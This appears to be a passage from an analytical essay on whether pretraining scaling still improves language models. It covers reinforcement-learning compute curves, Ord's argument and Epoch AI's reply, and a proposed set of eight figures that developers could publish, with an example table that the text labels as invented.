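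Testing models on text written after their training data ends favors the model with the later cutoff. Suppose one model's training text ends in January 2025 and another's in January 2026, and both are tested on articles from June 2026. The older model has missed 17 months of news and the newer one five, so the older model will do worse on recent names and events even if the two had equally good pretraining. Testing both on articles from several months would show how quickly each model's loss rises with time since its cutoff, and so how much of the gap comes from the difference in cutoffs.

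### Direct answers and obscure facts

A tester can also switch off written reasoning and ask for the answer immediately, so the model can't make up for a weak base model by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning. OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o this way.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports in a footnote that models' ability to reason within a single pass through the network appears to be growing exponentially. The footnote adds that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause and that the trend may require larger models. This would be some of the best evidence that pretraining still improves models, but the footnote gives no figures. Post-training could also contribute, because developers can train a model to directly give answers it previously reached by reasoning.

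Recall of obscure facts is less sensitive to reasoning. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasoning helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the hardest, which suggests that it helps a model retrieve facts but doesn't give it new ones. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which get more computing time per answer, scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. (GPT-5.4 Pro gained 5.5 points, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

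With reasoning off, GPT-5 scored 75.8%, the releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored 68% to 72%, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. The jump of about ten points at GPT-5.5 corresponds to more than four times the effective knowledge capacity. The jump fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 had a new base model, though a change in how often the model refuses could account for part of it.

OpenAI probably changed its base model at least once between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, although The Next Web's headline implied that it kept the same one. In the paper's comparison of wrong answers, models with a common base typically give the same wrong answer to at least 30% of the rare-fact questions they both miss, but the share was below 10% for each step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Each comparison rests on only 11 to 48 questions, though, and the test can't distinguish a new pretraining run from heavy further training of an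 old base.

### The same reinforcement learning on different base models

Reinforcement learning has little to work with if the base model almost never gets an answer right. Shen and colleagues tested how much the base model matters. They took chess models of four sizes, each at several stages of pretraining, and trained them all to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward only when the model solved the whole puzzle. With N for parameters and D for pretraining tokens, their results fit this formula:

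score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The first term is the score a model reaches at a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning (RL) compute. Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.99 at the largest reference amount. The second term contains g, the number of points the model gains each time RL compute grows tenfold. This gain rose with the amount of pretraining text and, more weakly, with model size.

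More pretraining therefore raised the scores and made reinforcement learning more productive. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they pretrained mostly on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They describe the formula as a local trend because the gains shrink as a model approaches a perfect score.

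If pretraining and reinforcement learning are complements in this way, nobody can divide a model's improvement neatly between them. Suppose an old base model scores 40 with the old post-training and 50 with the new, while a new base model scores 50 and 70. The better base adds 10 points under the old post-training and 20 under the new, so pretraining's share of the improvement depends on which post-training is used for the comparison.

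The chess results also show why a shift in spending towards reinforcement learning is weak evidence that pretraining scaling is exhausted. Shen and colleagues used their formula to calculate the best way to divide a compute budget, and reinforcement learning's share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A developer using the formula would therefore give reinforcement learning a larger share as its budget grew, but would still spend most of its compute on pretraining.

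The two kinds of training also improved different things. Reinforcement learning made a single attempt at a puzzle more likely to succeed. In the larger models, it hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that chance further than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning.

Experiments on ordinary language models mostly show that larger ones gain more from reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under four reward schemes. The larger models learned faster and more steadily, and finished with higher success rates. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also found that larger models learn more efficiently, but that this advantage levels off as models grow.

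*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) contains the largest open comparison. It applies the same reinforcement learning (RL) to a dense model with 8 billion parameters and to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 109 billion in total. Scout overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute and was on course to level off much higher. But these are only two models, and they differ in design as well as size. The saving also leaves out the compute used to pretrain Scout.

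### How far reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They measured how often a model solved mathematics problems held out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, three times C_mid gives 90% of the gain and ten times gives 99%, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

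When the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on the 8-billion-parameter model, it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

But the ceiling doesn't depend only on the base model. Using more precise arithmetic in the last step of the network raised one recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first. Khatri and colleagues held the model and the set of problems fixed, so a developer who adds new kinds of problems may find further gains after those from the original set run out.

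### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) returns very little per unit of compute. He starts from two charts of scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The score rises from about 20% to 80% with about a hundred times more reasoning at run time, but only from about 33% to 66% with a similar increase in RL compute.

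The second slope is roughly half the first, so Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%. Taking his percentages literally gives about 4,300, which shows how sensitive the result is to reading points off a chart. A later chart for o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute, which supports the rough size of his estimate.

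Ord then compares this with pretraining, where compute grew about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. He cites two estimates, one of them from 2021, that a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in run-time compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as run-time reasoning does for the same gain, he estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times the RL compute.

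Like Epoch AI, Ord thinks reinforcement learning (RL) was a compute-efficient way to improve models only while it made up a small share of total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing RL compute another tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025.

Ord concludes that the gains reinforcement learning can deliver with little compute are nearly over, and that developers will have to rely on longer, more expensive reasoning. His essay treats pretraining scaling as having stalled, but his figures also give developers a reason to resume it. If a GPT-sized jump takes two tenfold increases in pretraining compute and six in reinforcement learning compute, then once a developer uses equal compute for both, the next tenfold increase in pretraining improves the model three times as much as the same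 increase in reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning (RL) helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It also agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, adding reasoning time often seems more efficient than adding RL compute. But it doubts the 10,000 figure, because the charts have few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axes.

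Better algorithms could also change the slope. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. If newer methods doubled the slope Ord measured, his 10,000-fold increase in compute would fall to 100-fold, and his million-fold increase to 1,000-fold. But the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so it's unclear whether OpenAI got a similar improvement.

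Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of longer reasoning is temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, and the cost had fallen roughly threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models.

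Gundlach and colleagues measured a similar fall, but they also found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models had stayed flat or risen, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. The large savings therefore go only to people who are content with last year's level of ability.

Another dispute is whether longer reasoning explains recent progress at all. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model uses more tokens on a bigger job, just as a person would take more hours. On this view, a developer is getting better performance from extra reasoning only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same job.

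Redwood Research checked whether rising spending per task drove the progress in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. The cost of the AI relative to a human hadn't risen across successive leading models, and capping the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the trend. This is good evidence that rising spending didn't drive the progress, but it doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training did. Tokens also got cheaper, so models may have reasoned for longer at the same relative cost.

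In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord saw some remaining gains from pretraining and expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also noted that reinforcement learning mostly improves abilities whose results a computer can check, while pretraining doesn't require checkable results.

### Eight figures a developer could publish

To settle whether pretraining scaling worked for one generation, a developer would need to train a second, smaller base model as a control. The control should use the same text sources and methods as the main model but a tenth of the pretraining compute, with the best split between parameters and tokens for both models. It must not be distilled from the main model. Both models should then get the same post-training recipe and the same amount of RL compute.

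The developer would publish the ratio of pretraining compute, three losses and four scores. The numbers here are invented:

| Figure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, as a ratio | 1 | 10 |
| Forecast loss on new text, in bits per byte | | 0.570 |
| Measured loss on the same text | 0.600 | 0.572 |
| Score when answering directly | 41% | 52% |
| Score with up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 68% | 77% |

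The developer has to make the forecast from smaller runs before training the larger model, and could file it with an outside auditor. The losses come from the base models and the scores from the post-trained ones. The test should include tasks that the reinforcement learning didn't cover, and neither model should score close to full marks.

In this example, the loss fell by 0.028 when the developer had forecast 0.030, and both scores rose by about ten points. Pretraining scaling worked. Other results would mean other things:

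| Larger model's loss | Larger model's scores | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Close to forecast | Higher both ways | More pretraining still lowers loss and improves abilities |
| Close to forecast | Higher only when answering directly | More pretraining saves reasoning time, so its value depends on serving costs |
| Close to forecast | Higher only with reasoning | The larger base makes better use of reasoning |
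| Close to forecast | No higher | Loss still follows the law, but the tested abilities don't improve |
| Well above forecast | Higher | More pretraining helps, but lowers loss less than expected |
| Well above forecast | No higher | The strongest evidence of exhaustion that one generation could provide |

Khatri and colleagues repeated the same RL run three times and estimated the error in its ceiling at about two percentage points. If each score has an independent error of that size, a gap of less than about three points could easily be noise. The developer would also have to rule out a fault in the run before attributing a missed forecast to the law.

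The eight figures can't show whether reinforcement learning (RL) would have been a better use of the money. To test this, the developer could give the smaller model ten times the RL compute and publish its two new scores. If the original RL run and the smaller model's pretraining each used one unit of compute, both models would use 11 units in total, with the larger one using 10 for pretraining and 1 for RL, and the smaller one using 1 for pretraining and 10 for RL. If the smaller model did better, developers would have good reason to shift spending to RL, even though pretraining still worked.

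The basic test takes much less compute, because the smaller model needs 2 units in all, which adds about 18% to the larger model's 11. The developer could also keep the actual compute and parameter counts secret by publishing a ratio. OpenAI's loss curve already provides something close to one of the eight figures, the larger model's measured loss, but it measures loss on code instead of newly written text.
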